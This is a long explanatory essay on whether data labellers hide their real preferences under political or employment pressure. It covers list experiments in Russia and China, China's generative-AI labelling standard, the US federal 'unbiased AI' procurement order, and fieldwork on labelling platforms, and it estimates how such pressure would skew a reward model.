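A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing who holds it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran several in Russia in early 2015. Interviewers showed a random half of their respondents the names of three politicians and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. The other half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's. In January, the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second group 1.92. Because the groups were random, they should have supported the first three politicians equally, so the difference of 0.81 implies that 81% of Russians supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did.

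A respondent in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal whether he supports Putin. But an answer of "none" reveals that he does not, and an answer of "four" reveals that he does. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless items so that few people agree with all or none of them.

The method's main cost is precision. Let N be the number of respondents, p the true share who hold the sensitive view, V the variance of the count of harmless items, and C the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. With two equal groups, the standard error of the estimate is

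SE = √[ (p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1) ]

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated typical values from past studies of 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. With 2,000 respondents and p at 0.5, the standard error is √(3.35 / 1,999), or 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for a direct question. The 95% margin is therefore about 8 points either way instead of 2. Nearly all of the 3.35 comes from the harmless items, noise that the researchers added on purpose. A list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

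A biased but precise answer can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, according to a later list of corrections, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. A study of that size can reliably detect misreporting only if the bias is above 16 points. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues examined, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate answer.

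Some designs do better. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them, roughly halves the variance.

### Russia and the problem of artificial deflation

The 2015 results suggested that Putin's popularity was mostly real. The 81% estimate had an interval of 70% to 91%, so its five-point difference from the result of the direct question could easily be due to chance.

The same team repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022, after Putin had become less popular and the state more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports much wider gaps. As a placebo test, the team also asked about people whom Russians should have no reason to fear praising or criticising, such as Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, and Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982. If fear causes the gap for Putin, there should be no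 gap for these figures.

| Date | Person | Asked directly | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% (70–91) | 79% (69–89) |
| Early 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | – |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% (30–50) | 44% (36–53) |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% (25–44) | – |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% (36–56) | 48% (38–57) |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% (30–47) | – |
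| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% (54–72) | 55% (46–64) |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% (32–49) | 23% (14–33) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. In March 2021, switching from a direct to an indirect question lowered measured support for Castro as much as for Putin. The likely cause is artificial deflation, in which people undercount the items on a list, and undercount more when the list is longer. This lowers the second group's average and makes the extra person look less popular than he is. Frye and colleagues write that without the placebo tests, they might have made strong and possibly wrong claims about how many Russians were lying.

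A crude correction is to subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. In June 2022, the first pair of lists gave gaps of 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, which leaves 7 points that could be due to fear. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. The second pair used a different kind of harmless item, such as reading more than one newspaper a week, and gave gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves no gap to attribute to fear. The surveys are therefore consistent with anything from no concealment to quite a lot.

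Frye and colleagues think deflation is a more likely cause of the gaps than fear. For fear to explain them, questions about Castro and Brezhnev would have to be about as sensitive as questions about Putin, and questions about Castro would have to have become much more sensitive since 2015. Fear would also have to fit the results for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just jailed. Russians had good reason to hide their support for him, yet in February 2021 his support was 20% on the direct question and 21% and 15% on two lists. If deflation lowered those list figures too, he was more popular than people admitted.

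Careless answers could also explain some of the results. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of them support the extra politician. This pulls estimates of support towards 50%. It fits Putin's figures for June 2022, which stayed above 50%, and it could have kept Navalny's from falling. But it cannot explain why Putin's support in February 2021 was 63% on the direct question and only 40% on the list, because random answers would not pull a figure past 50%. Nor can it explain why support for Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had stood for president as the Communist candidate, was 30% on the direct question and 18% on the list, because carelessness should have raised it.

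### Before and after a crackdown

Russian security services poisoned Navalny in August 2020, and the authorities arrested him when he came home in January 2021. Mass protests followed, and the police detained many demonstrators. The dates of the surveys allow a rough comparison of answers before and after the arrest. Support for Putin on the direct question was 63% in November 2020, February 2021 and March 2021. The list estimates of his support were 54% and 50% in November, 40% in February, and 40% and 44% in March.

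If the list experiments are accurate, about a tenth of Russians stopped supporting Putin during the crackdown but kept saying that they supported him. However, several of the confidence intervals overlap, and the team did not run a placebo test in November, so we can't tell whether the lists already underestimated support as much then as they did in March. A convincing study of a crackdown needs to ask the same placebo question before and after it.

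Changes over time can still be informative if the list's faults stay the same. Between June 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points on the direct question and by 15 to 17 points on comparable lists. Frye and colleagues take the similar rises as a sign that the increase was genuine.

Surveys also miss people who refuse to take part. Between 43% and 54% of the people approached in these Russian surveys cooperated. If frightened people refused more often than others, the results would understate opposition even if every recorded answer were honest, and a list experiment could not correct this.

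### Support for the war in Ukraine

Polls early in the invasion of Ukraine found that up to 80% of Russians supported it. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, tested this during the war by comparing a list experiment with a direct question in an online sample of 3,000 Russians. They still found high support, but concluded in an article for the London School of Economics, *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), that a significant percentage of Russians were probably hiding their views.

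Frye and colleagues recommended placebo tests for experiments like this one. Deflation would make the experiment overstate how many people hid their opposition to the war. The experiment could also understate that number, because another team found that an online list experiment overstated Putin's popularity. The war experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some Russians concealed their views, but only weak evidence of how many did.

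### China

Direct surveys in China regularly find that about 90% of people say they support the Communist Party or trust the central government. Researchers disagree about how many of these answers are sincere.

Robinson and Tannenberg put four list experiments into a web survey, which they first described in a working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018). All four showed that people overstated their support, by 16 to 22 points. An earlier list experiment in Beijing by Dai (2014) also found that people censored themselves, and more on some questions than on others. Later estimates vary. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, a blog post, collects the following figures for people's real views, to which the last column adds the gap from direct questions:

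| Study | Subject | List estimate | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Confidence in national government | 66% | 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Trust in central government | 77% | 5 to 14 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | 25 to 30 points |

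The range for Nicholson and Huang also covers local government, which 67% of people trusted according to their list.

Carter, Carter and Schick's list experiment had the broadest sample of the web surveys. A market research firm recruited about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi and 86% said China's system of government was best. On the lists, support for the system fell to just over 50%. Of the 64% who said in June that they would not protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason, or about 5% of all respondents. On the lists, nearly 40% of respondents said that fear kept them from protesting.

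These are large effects, but the article describes no placebo test. Castro's gaps in 2021 and 2022 ranged from 14 to 31 points, so deflation on that scale could explain half to all of the 28.5-point average gap that the article reports (25.5 in its conclusion). Deflation can't explain the protest result as easily, because it lowers list estimates and this estimate was higher than the direct answer. Inattentive respondents could have raised the estimate by picking numbers at random, although the researchers report that the results held when they excluded people who seemed careless.

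They also argue that their figures are upper bounds on support, because people who fear online surveillance might not trust a list either. As evidence, they note that support fell further on questions that did not name Xi. But those questions asked about different things, and someone can admire Xi and still think the system needs reform.

Other researchers have found less concealment. Tang added list experiments to the World Values Survey in China and found that people overstated their trust in the national government by only about 4 points. Critics replied that officials could check some of his harmless items, such as going to a sports match every week. Interviewers have also reported that respondents sometimes count the items on their fingers, which gives away their answers. Nicholson and Huang, in *Making the List*, found that people overstated their trust in both central and local government,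 but that a majority did trust the central government, and that people feared the central government more than local government. They found no evidence that most people supported removing the limit on presidential terms when it was removed in 2018, so respondents were at least willing to signal disapproval indirectly.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) compares how often people declined to assess their government with how often they declined to answer harmless questions. Citizens who are afraid to assess their government might be expected to show a larger difference. In many authoritarian countries, the difference was no larger than in democracies. Shen and Truex infer that questions about the government may not be very sensitive in many places. Their method would miss frightened people who lie instead of staying silent, and refusing to answer a question about the president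 may itself look suspicious.

The Chinese studies used different questions, samples and methods, so their disagreement is not surprising. All the list experiments found that people overstated their support, but also that most people did support or trust the national leadership. A developer would therefore also be wrong to treat every favourable Chinese judgement as the product of fear.

### Which groups conceal more

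Developers might hope to identify the most fearful labellers and give their labels less weight. Carter, Carter and Schick report that ethnic minorities concealed more than the Han majority. In June, minorities were more likely than Han respondents to say they supported Xi, but on the lists their support was about 20 points lower.

This evidence is fragile. Only about one respondent in ten belonged to a minority, which leaves around 100 people in each half of the experiment. By the formula above, an estimate from these 200 people has a margin of error of about 25 points. The article's appendix also shows that the direct answers reversed in November, when Han respondents were slightly more likely than minorities to say they supported Xi. Blair and colleagues calculate that even a study of 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 points.

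Different groups may also hide opposite views. A labeller in the capital might hide her doubts about the government, while one who works for a foreign company might hide her support because she expects the client to disapprove. Their misreports could cancel out when their labels are averaged, giving a sensitivity bias of zero.

### The usual size of the bias

Blair and colleagues combined three decades of list experiments to estimate how far off direct answers usually are. In 21 experiments where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime, people overstated it by an average of 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 21. The bias varied widely between settings, and the middle half of true biases probably runs from 4.5 to 23.9 points. In 13 experiments where researchers expected people to hide criticism or opposition, people understated it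 by about 8 points, with an interval of 0 to 16.

Artificial deflation may have affected these averages, because it raises estimates of exaggerated support and lowers estimates of hidden opposition. If people misreported both to the same extent, deflation of 3 points would turn a true bias of 11 points into the observed 14 for support and 8 for opposition. That is only a rough guess, since people may misreport one more than the other.

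Blair and colleagues found little bias on many other subjects. For racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice, the average difference was 4 points or less, which was smaller than they had expected and could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that admitting a prejudice to a stranger risks only embarrassment, while criticising a dictator may risk prison. Developers should not assume that every delicate topic produces dishonest labels.

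### Fear, colleagues and unclear rules

List experiments measure whether people conceal their views, but not why. In an experiment in Zimbabwe, published in 2019, Young induced fear directly by asking citizens to reflect on their past experiences of state repression. She found that even mild fear made them less willing to engage in dissent.

The result matters for labelling because the participants' actual risk had not changed. In Kuran's theory, people weigh the likely consequences of speaking out, but a frightened person may become cautious without doing so. A labeller who has just read about arrests in her city might avoid the frank answer even if she knows the police will never see her choice. However, Young measured people's willingness to dissent, not how honestly they judge a text.

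People may also worry more about what others think of them than about the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship* examines political discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and treats silence there as a way to avoid other users' disapproval. Labellers who discuss hard cases in a group chat might feel similar pressure, and a promise to keep their labels from the government would not relieve it.

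People also differ in how they respond to political pressure. *Jennifer Pan*, the political scientist's entry in the Women Also Know Stuff directory, describes a study of teachers at Confucius Institutes, the language centres that China sponsors abroad. The teachers had broad objectives but no specific rules about politics. The study, which combined interviews, a global survey and an experiment, found that women tended to comply by discussing sensitive subjects openly to persuade students of the Chinese government's view, while men tended to defend the party line forcefully and close the discussion.

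If labellers behaved like these teachers, some would reward a long answer that argues for the official position and others would reward a refusal to discuss it. A developer who looked only for refusals would miss the bias towards the official position.

### Would labellers behave like survey respondents?

Kuran's theory implies that a labeller has reason to falsify her preference only if she thinks someone could trace her choice and punish her for it. In Blair and colleagues' account of sensitivity bias, the respondent must also have someone in mind who might judge her answer, and must think she knows which answer that person prefers.

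Whom a survey respondent has in mind when answering depends partly on who she thinks is asking. Blair, Coppock and Moor show in *Supplementary Materials for When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* that respondents to Afrobarometer, a survey project covering many African countries, have very different ideas about who is behind it. Labellers have even less information, since many platforms do not name their client. One labeller may think the client is an American technology company, while another may think it is her own government. Labellers may also have their employers in mind, because employers can withhold work without involving the police. Blair and colleagues cite research suggesting that Russian survey respondents may think of their employers for a similar reason.

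Labels are easier to trace to a person than most survey answers, because a labelling company usually needs an account for each worker to pay her and check her work, whereas a pollster can discard names. But labellers don't face an interviewer in person, and their data consist of thousands of choices that few people will ever read. Whether labelling feels safer than an interview probably depends on the country and the platform.

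Labellers can give a non-political reason for their choice more easily than people who are asked in a survey whether they support the president. They only have to say which of two texts is better, and a labeller who picks the critical one can say that it was clearer or had fewer mistakes. She may also be unsure which answer the authorities would prefer, especially if both mix praise with criticism. The bias on most political pairs should therefore be smaller than in surveys about the leader, but it could be just as large on a pair where one answer plainly accuses the president of a crime and the other defends him.

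A bias of average size could reverse the result on close questions. Suppose 60% of labellers in a country privately prefer the frank answer, and pressure lowers the share who choose it by 14 points. The frank answer then wins only 46% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the evasive one higher. If 75% preferred the frank answer, it would still win 61% of comparisons, although the learned gap in reward would shrink from 1.10 to 0.45. A bias of 28 points, as in some of the Chinese studies, would reverse that result too. These figures assume that every label on the question comes from that country and that survey biases carry over to labelling point for point, which nobody has established.

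None of the surveys above tested labellers, and none of the rating and preference studies described earlier varied whether an employer or official could see people's choices. This research therefore provides no direct evidence on whether labellers answer honestly under political pressure.

### An experiment with visible and private choices

A list experiment would be a poor way to find out. It produces a count for a group rather than a label for each answer, so it could serve only as an occasional check. It also needs thousands of people in one country. Even Nvidia's large pool of labellers was spread over so many countries that most countries would have far too few.

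A better experiment would randomise whether a supervisor can see each labeller's choices. In the visible group, the screen would show the labeller's name and a notice that a supervisor reviews individual answers. In the private group, a notice would explain that the company pays for completed work but stores the choices without names. Both notices must be true, because a false one would deceive people about their safety, and those who found out would have no reason to trust the company's later promises.

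Every labeller would judge three kinds of pairs, each with one frank answer and one vague answer of similar length and quality. Some would concern the labeller's own government, some a foreign government, and some a dull subject such as choosing a bicycle. The dull pairs serve the same purpose as Castro did in Russia. Being watched may make people work more carefully or favour whatever style they think the supervisor likes, and those effects should appear on bicycles too. The effect of political pressure is

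(private − visible on home politics) − (private − visible on bicycles)

where each term is the share of labellers who chose the frank answer. Suppose 64% choose it in private and 52% when visible on home politics, while the figures for bicycles are 80% and 83%. The effect is 12 − (−3) = 15 points. If the pairs about a foreign government give a similar figure, people are probably being cautious about politics in general. If that figure is close to zero, their caution concerns their own government.

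Direct choices are much less noisy than lists. With 500 labellers in each group and one pair about home politics each, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between the visible and private groups. With the same 1,000 people, comparing a list with a direct question could reliably detect only a bias of at least 16 points. Subtracting the result for bicycles adds noise, but giving each labeller several pairs of each kind would reduce it. Recruitment should be possible, since nearly 4,000 Russians took part in a wartime survey experiment through Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform.

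After labellers finish, the researchers should also ask them who they think could see their choices and which answer that person would have wanted. A labeller who thinks the supervisor is a Californian engineer may choose frank answers more often when their choices are visible, while one who thinks it is a local official may choose them less often. Without these questions, the two effects could cancel out and make the labellers seem honest.

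The visible condition could put people at risk in countries that punish dissent, because it records the political judgements of named people. In those countries, researchers should compare the company's ordinary conditions only with more private ones, so that nobody is worse off for taking part. They should also leave out any pair that could get a labeller into serious trouble, so the experiment would miss the topics where fear is greatest.

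A clear difference between the groups would be strong evidence that visibility changes labels. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because labellers in the private group may not believe that their choices are private. A promise of anonymity can also backfire by making a question seem more dangerous. To test whether labellers doubt the promise, a second private group could work without accounts, on a shared computer in a place they already trust. If they chose frank answers more often than the first private group, the promise alone had not been enough.

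## State rules for labellers

China has a national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, on labelling data to train generative AI. It covers who may work as a labeller, how companies should check labels, and what content disqualifies an answer from winning a comparison.

In April 2024, the Chinese authorities released a draft security specification for generative AI data labelling and invited comments. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of that draft by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards body jointly issued the final version, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, hosts the final text in Chinese, though CSET had found no public copy when it published its translation.

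### A voluntary standard under binding rules

The standard adds detail to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding rules that seven Chinese government agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Developers must write clear labelling guidelines, check samples of the labels for accuracy and train their labellers. They must also explain the guidelines to inspectors on request. Their services must uphold "socialist core values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power.

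The standard is voluntary. The T in its number marks it as recommended, and a retailer's listing, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes it as recommended and valid. But companies have good reason to follow it. Services that can influence public opinion must register with the regulators, and a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supports that process. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the companion standard includes a shorter version of the main rules on training, testing and reviewing labellers.

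Some companies that train models in China helped write the rules. The drafters of the final text include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the Beijing police's centre for AI safety.

### From training to the finished label

The standard separates functional labels, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid harmful answers. Labellers can express either kind as a preference label, which the final text defines as a score or ranking they give several answers "according to preference".

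Before they start work, labellers must take a course on the guidelines, typical risks and respect for the law, and then pass a test. They retake both from time to time, and whenever the guidelines change substantially. The company suspends or cancels the qualification of anyone who fails.

A reviewer must approve every safety label. If several labellers disagree about an item, or someone disputes the result, an arbitrator makes and records the final decision. One person can therefore decide the winner under these rules, whereas Nvidia's team discarded pairs on which its labellers disagreed too much.

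When someone corrects a label, the company must record the old and new versions, the times, and information about the original labeller and the person who made the correction. The wording might allow a staff number instead of a name, but a company that pays its workers could match the number to a person.

In a safety comparison, the preferred answer must contain none of the risks on an official list and must respond safely and reasonably to any risk in the prompt. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail the check, the company must discard the batch.

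The final text confirms all the main provisions of the draft, but it changes several details:

| Provision | 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Ratings or rankings of several answers | Confirmed |
| Training and test | Required before work starts | Confirmed, with knowledge of the law added to the test |
| Loss of qualification | After a failed retest | Confirmed |
| Record of corrections | Identifies both people and both versions | Confirmed |
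| Arbitrator | Approves a result or sends it back | Confirmed, and may also discard it |
| No risky content in preferred answers | Required | Confirmed |
| Batch void above 5% | Required | Confirmed |
| Recommended share of safety labels | 30% of fine-tuning labels | 3% of all labels |
| List of risks | In the draft's own Appendix C | In the companion standard |
| Chinese-made labelling platforms | Preferred | Dropped |

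The final text gives no reason for the cut from 30% to 3%.

### What counts as a risk

Appendix C of the draft lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, on violations of socialist core values, contains the openly political items. These are inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image, and encouraging separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The group also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits. The final text refers to the companion standard, which has essentially the same list.

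Neither list mentions the Communist Party, but CSET describes the draft as requiring censorship of content that criticises Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. This reading is reasonable because the list doesn't define harm to the country's image, and a cautious company could apply the phrase to almost any serious criticism of the government.

The other four groups are much less political. They cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Many developers elsewhere would want to avoid the same things.

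Much of the standard concerns ordinary quality and data security. Companies must fix security flaws in their labelling platforms and keep unauthorised people out of the rooms where labellers work. Reviewers check for typing errors, irrelevant answers, outdated information and arguments that don't support their conclusions. The worked examples in the final text are about a trip to Beijing, pirated software and a perpetual motion machine. In the Beijing example, the rejected answer advises the traveller to visit Nanjing instead.

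But the rules on accuracy and on political risk can conflict. For example, the standard requires functional labels to be accurate about historical events, and an accurate account of a famine or a massacre might harm the country's image. A company would probably put the rules on political risk first, because the penalty for breaking them is harsher. If a reviewer finds an inaccurate functional label, the company has to redo that label, but if the reviewer finds illegal or harmful content, the company has to discard the whole batch.

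### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks why only one party governs China, and the model produces three answers. The critical answer says that the Communist Party doesn't let rivals compete for power and has jailed people who tried to found an opposition party. The official answer says that history and the people chose the Party, and that it consults eight smaller parties. The third answer politely declines to discuss the subject. The standard contains no political example like this one, but a cautious company would probably apply it as follows.

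First, before any labeller sees the prompt, the people who write the company's guidelines decide whether the critical answer harms the country's image or encourages opposition to the socialist system. If they decide it does, it can't be the preferred answer.

They also have to decide whether the model should refuse. Under the companion standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer everything else. Companies test this with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes. The company could therefore mark down the refusal too, leaving the official answer rated highest. This fits another provision in the final text, which requires guidelines to help labellers give "positively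 guiding" answers that avoid risks.

The labeller then ranks the answers. Suppose she privately thinks the critical one is the most accurate. If she follows the guidelines, she puts the official answer first, the reviewer approves it, and her own opinion is never recorded. If she puts the critical answer first, the reviewer rejects the label or, when another labeller has ranked the answers differently, the case goes to the arbitrator. Either way, the company will correct or discard her label, and it will record any correction as her mistake.

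A labeller's beliefs therefore have almost no effect on the data. Suppose labellers follow the guidelines on 80% of comparisons between an official answer and a critical one, and reviewers correct 90% of the rest. The official answer then wins 98% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a gap of ln(98 / 2), or about 3.9 points, in favour of the official answer. The result is the same whether a tenth of the labellers privately believe the official answer or nine-tenths do, as long as they follow the guidelines equally often.

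A company that treated the question as functional would have to leave out the critical answer, because functional data must not contain any of the listed risks. Safety comparisons can include it, but only as the rejected answer. Either way, the reward model would never receive an example in which the critical answer is preferred.

### Why this is not falsification

A labeller who follows a published rule is not falsifying her preference, because she isn't presenting the label as her own view. A developer who knows the rule has no reason to mistake the label for her opinion.

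The label would mislead anyone who later used it without knowing the rule. But some labellers may sincerely prefer the official answer, since surveys found that most people in China supported or trusted the national leadership, even after allowing for respondents who hid their real views.

Fear could still affect the cases that the guidelines don't settle. For example, two answers might explain why a river is polluted, but only one blames local officials. A labeller who thinks that answer is better may still avoid it because a reviewer could call it harmful, and her employer can easily use the records to trace the choice to her. However, the only penalty the standard sets for labellers is the loss of their qualification, and with it the right to use the platform. If the labeller hides her real preference, she may therefore do so because she fears losing her job rather than because she fears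 the police.

The records also make it easier for officials to trace labels, though only indirectly. Labels normally stay inside a company, but under the Interim Measures, Chinese inspectors can ask about the labelling guidelines and request data and technical help. It is unknown whether inspectors have ever asked to see one labeller's choices.

Many companies had probably adopted similar rules well before the standard took effect in November 2025. The companion standard grew out of a technical document that the same standards committee published in February 2024, and the Interim Measures are older still. Comparing labels from before and after November 2025 therefore wouldn't cleanly separate the effect of the rules from the effect of fear.

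### How many labels, and whether firms comply

The standard recommends at least 200 safety labels for each of 31 risks, or 6,200 in total. If safety labels are 3% of all labels, as the standard also recommends, the whole dataset has about 207,000. The three openly political risks account for 600 of these, or 0.3%. These figures are recommended minimums, and a company could collect far more political labels. But even 600 labels could include nearly every comparison on a subject such as one-party rule.

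The 5% rule is a weaker check on political content than it sounds. In a set of 6,200 safety labels, 310 could fail without voiding the batch. Those failures could all be among the 600 political labels, in which case more than half of the political labels would break the rules. The requirement that a reviewer approve every safety label therefore probably matters more.

None of these documents shows how many labels companies actually collect, or how strictly they apply the rules. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft industry guide to lawful labelling, cites the standard as one of the texts it depends on. This suggests that other Chinese standard-writers take the standard seriously, but not that companies follow it. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the companion standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

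Inspections may also fail to show whether labellers use their own judgement on political questions. The standard tells assessors to examine guidelines, test results, logs and samples of finished work. A company could satisfy assessors on all of these and still let labellers use their own judgement, as long as few of the sampled labels contain risky content.

Companies can also control what a model says about politics without using labellers. Under the companion standard, a developer must not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. The developer must also detect such content in users' prompts, and the recommended assessment uses a list of at least 10,000 keywords. In tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the 31 risks. The refusals that researchers observe in Chinese models could come from any of these measures, so researchers can't tell from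 the refusals how much the labels contributed.

### The American order on federal purchases

The United States government has also set political conditions on how companies build language models, but only for the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

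The order itself takes a partisan view of what counts as ideology. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive example, and includes in it critical race theory, "transgenderism" and the idea of unconscious bias. The government's later guidance repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI".

The White House budget office issued that guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists that deadline as having passed. Agencies can ask sellers about pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and post-training, the later stage that includes RLHF. They can also ask about training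 done abroad and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A developer that altered a model to meet the Chinese standard might therefore have to disclose this to an American agency.

At least one department was applying the policy by May 2026. That month, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) directed contracting officers to add a neutrality clause to new contracts for AI systems that use language models. The instruction exempts the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites. It took effect immediately and has no end date, whereas the budget office's guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

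The American rules are much narrower than the Chinese ones. They don't apply to models that companies sell only to the public, and the order states that the government should hesitate to regulate those. A developer can also avoid the rules by declining federal business, but one that accepts it faces binding terms. If its model breaks those terms and the developer doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

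Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance mentions labellers, so there is no required test for them, no required record of their mistakes and no rule about which answer they must prefer. The order could still change their work. Suppose a company's guidelines tell labellers to mark down answers that refer to a transgender person by the wrong pronoun. The company might delete that instruction to keep its federal customers, and the change might affect the public version too, because training a separate model for the government is expensive. Or it might keep the instruction and disclose it, which would leave the labels unchanged. The order allows this because sellers can meet its neutrality principle by publishing documents such as the model's specifications.

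## Working conditions and company instructions

China's labelling standard gives reviewers and an arbitrator the final decision on a label. Private companies elsewhere have similar hierarchies, although no law requires them. The best evidence on how these hierarchies work comes from researchers who have spent time in labelling offices, collected instructions and interviewed workers.

### Who decides what a label means

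For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The study draws on 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers who use labelled images.

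Clients usually supplied the categories, but one gave the Buenos Aires team film of a petrol station and asked them to count the vehicles and invent the categories themselves. Several team members worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, who checked quality. Labellers' questions went first to a reviewer, then to the team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. People at both companies defined quality as doing what the client expects.

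Elisabeth, a reviewer on the same team, recalled a project in which she was entirely sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been wrong. If she then labelled similar images the client's way, she did so because she believed those labels were correct.

For one client, labellers in Sofia had to assign each face in a set of family photographs a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Afroamerican". Ali, who managed the project, said it was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. Miceli and colleagues argue that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. That may be right, but most of the Sofia interviewees spoke limited English and the company's founder had proposed them for interview, so they may have had doubts that they couldn't or didn't want to express.

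Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended this research to three online platforms operating in Venezuela. (*Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, habits and tools through which power works.) They collected 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, 6 managers and 8 people from companies that order labels. The two studies are not fully independent, because both include the Buenos Aires company and some of the same interviews from it.

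Much of the work in both studies, such as outlining cars in street scenes, was very different from judging a chatbot. The closest task was on a platform that Miceli and Posada call Clickrating, where workers marked the better of two lists of search suggestions.

### How scoring rewards a good guess

In these studies, the client's influence begins with the guidelines. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, described a task on hateful posts. The real posts were less simple than the examples in the instructions, so he had to interpret them, but the client marked his work as wrong if it disagreed with his interpretation. He thought the client would not count a demand to "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. Workers on another task, which involved racist images, were instructed not to count antisemitic content as racist.

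The platforms then score the workers. According to Miceli and Posada, the software shows people an item they have already labelled and treats a changed answer as spam. It also includes items with known answers. Interviews and earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American platform, suggest that the software also compares workers' answers with each other and takes the most common one as correct. Workers' groups share guides that help members match the majority's answers.

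Workers can lose their accounts if they get a low score. One set of instructions included the words "We value your individual opinion" and ended with a warning that anyone who gave low-quality answers would be banned and not paid. All the platform workers in the study said that the software had often banned them from tasks. Workers could withdraw their earnings only after reaching a minimum of $5 to $12, and those who lost their accounts before then lost the money.

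The penalty was severe for Venezuelans, who earned about $20 a week on average from the platforms. That was more than 80 times the minimum wage, which workers put at about $1 a month in March 2021. Olivia, who has diabetes, had no other income and used her earnings to buy insulin.

A platform is much more likely than a government to trace a label to the labeller and punish her, because it already manages her account and scores her work automatically. Fear of losing work therefore probably affects far more labels than fear of the police.

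Suppose 60% of labellers privately prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A labeller who chooses B will match a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time, while one who chooses A will match 60% of the time. If half of those who prefer B switch to protect their agreement scores, A wins 80% of comparisons instead of 60%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 between the two answers instead of 0.41. The chance that two labellers agree rises from 52% to 68%, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the labels had improved.

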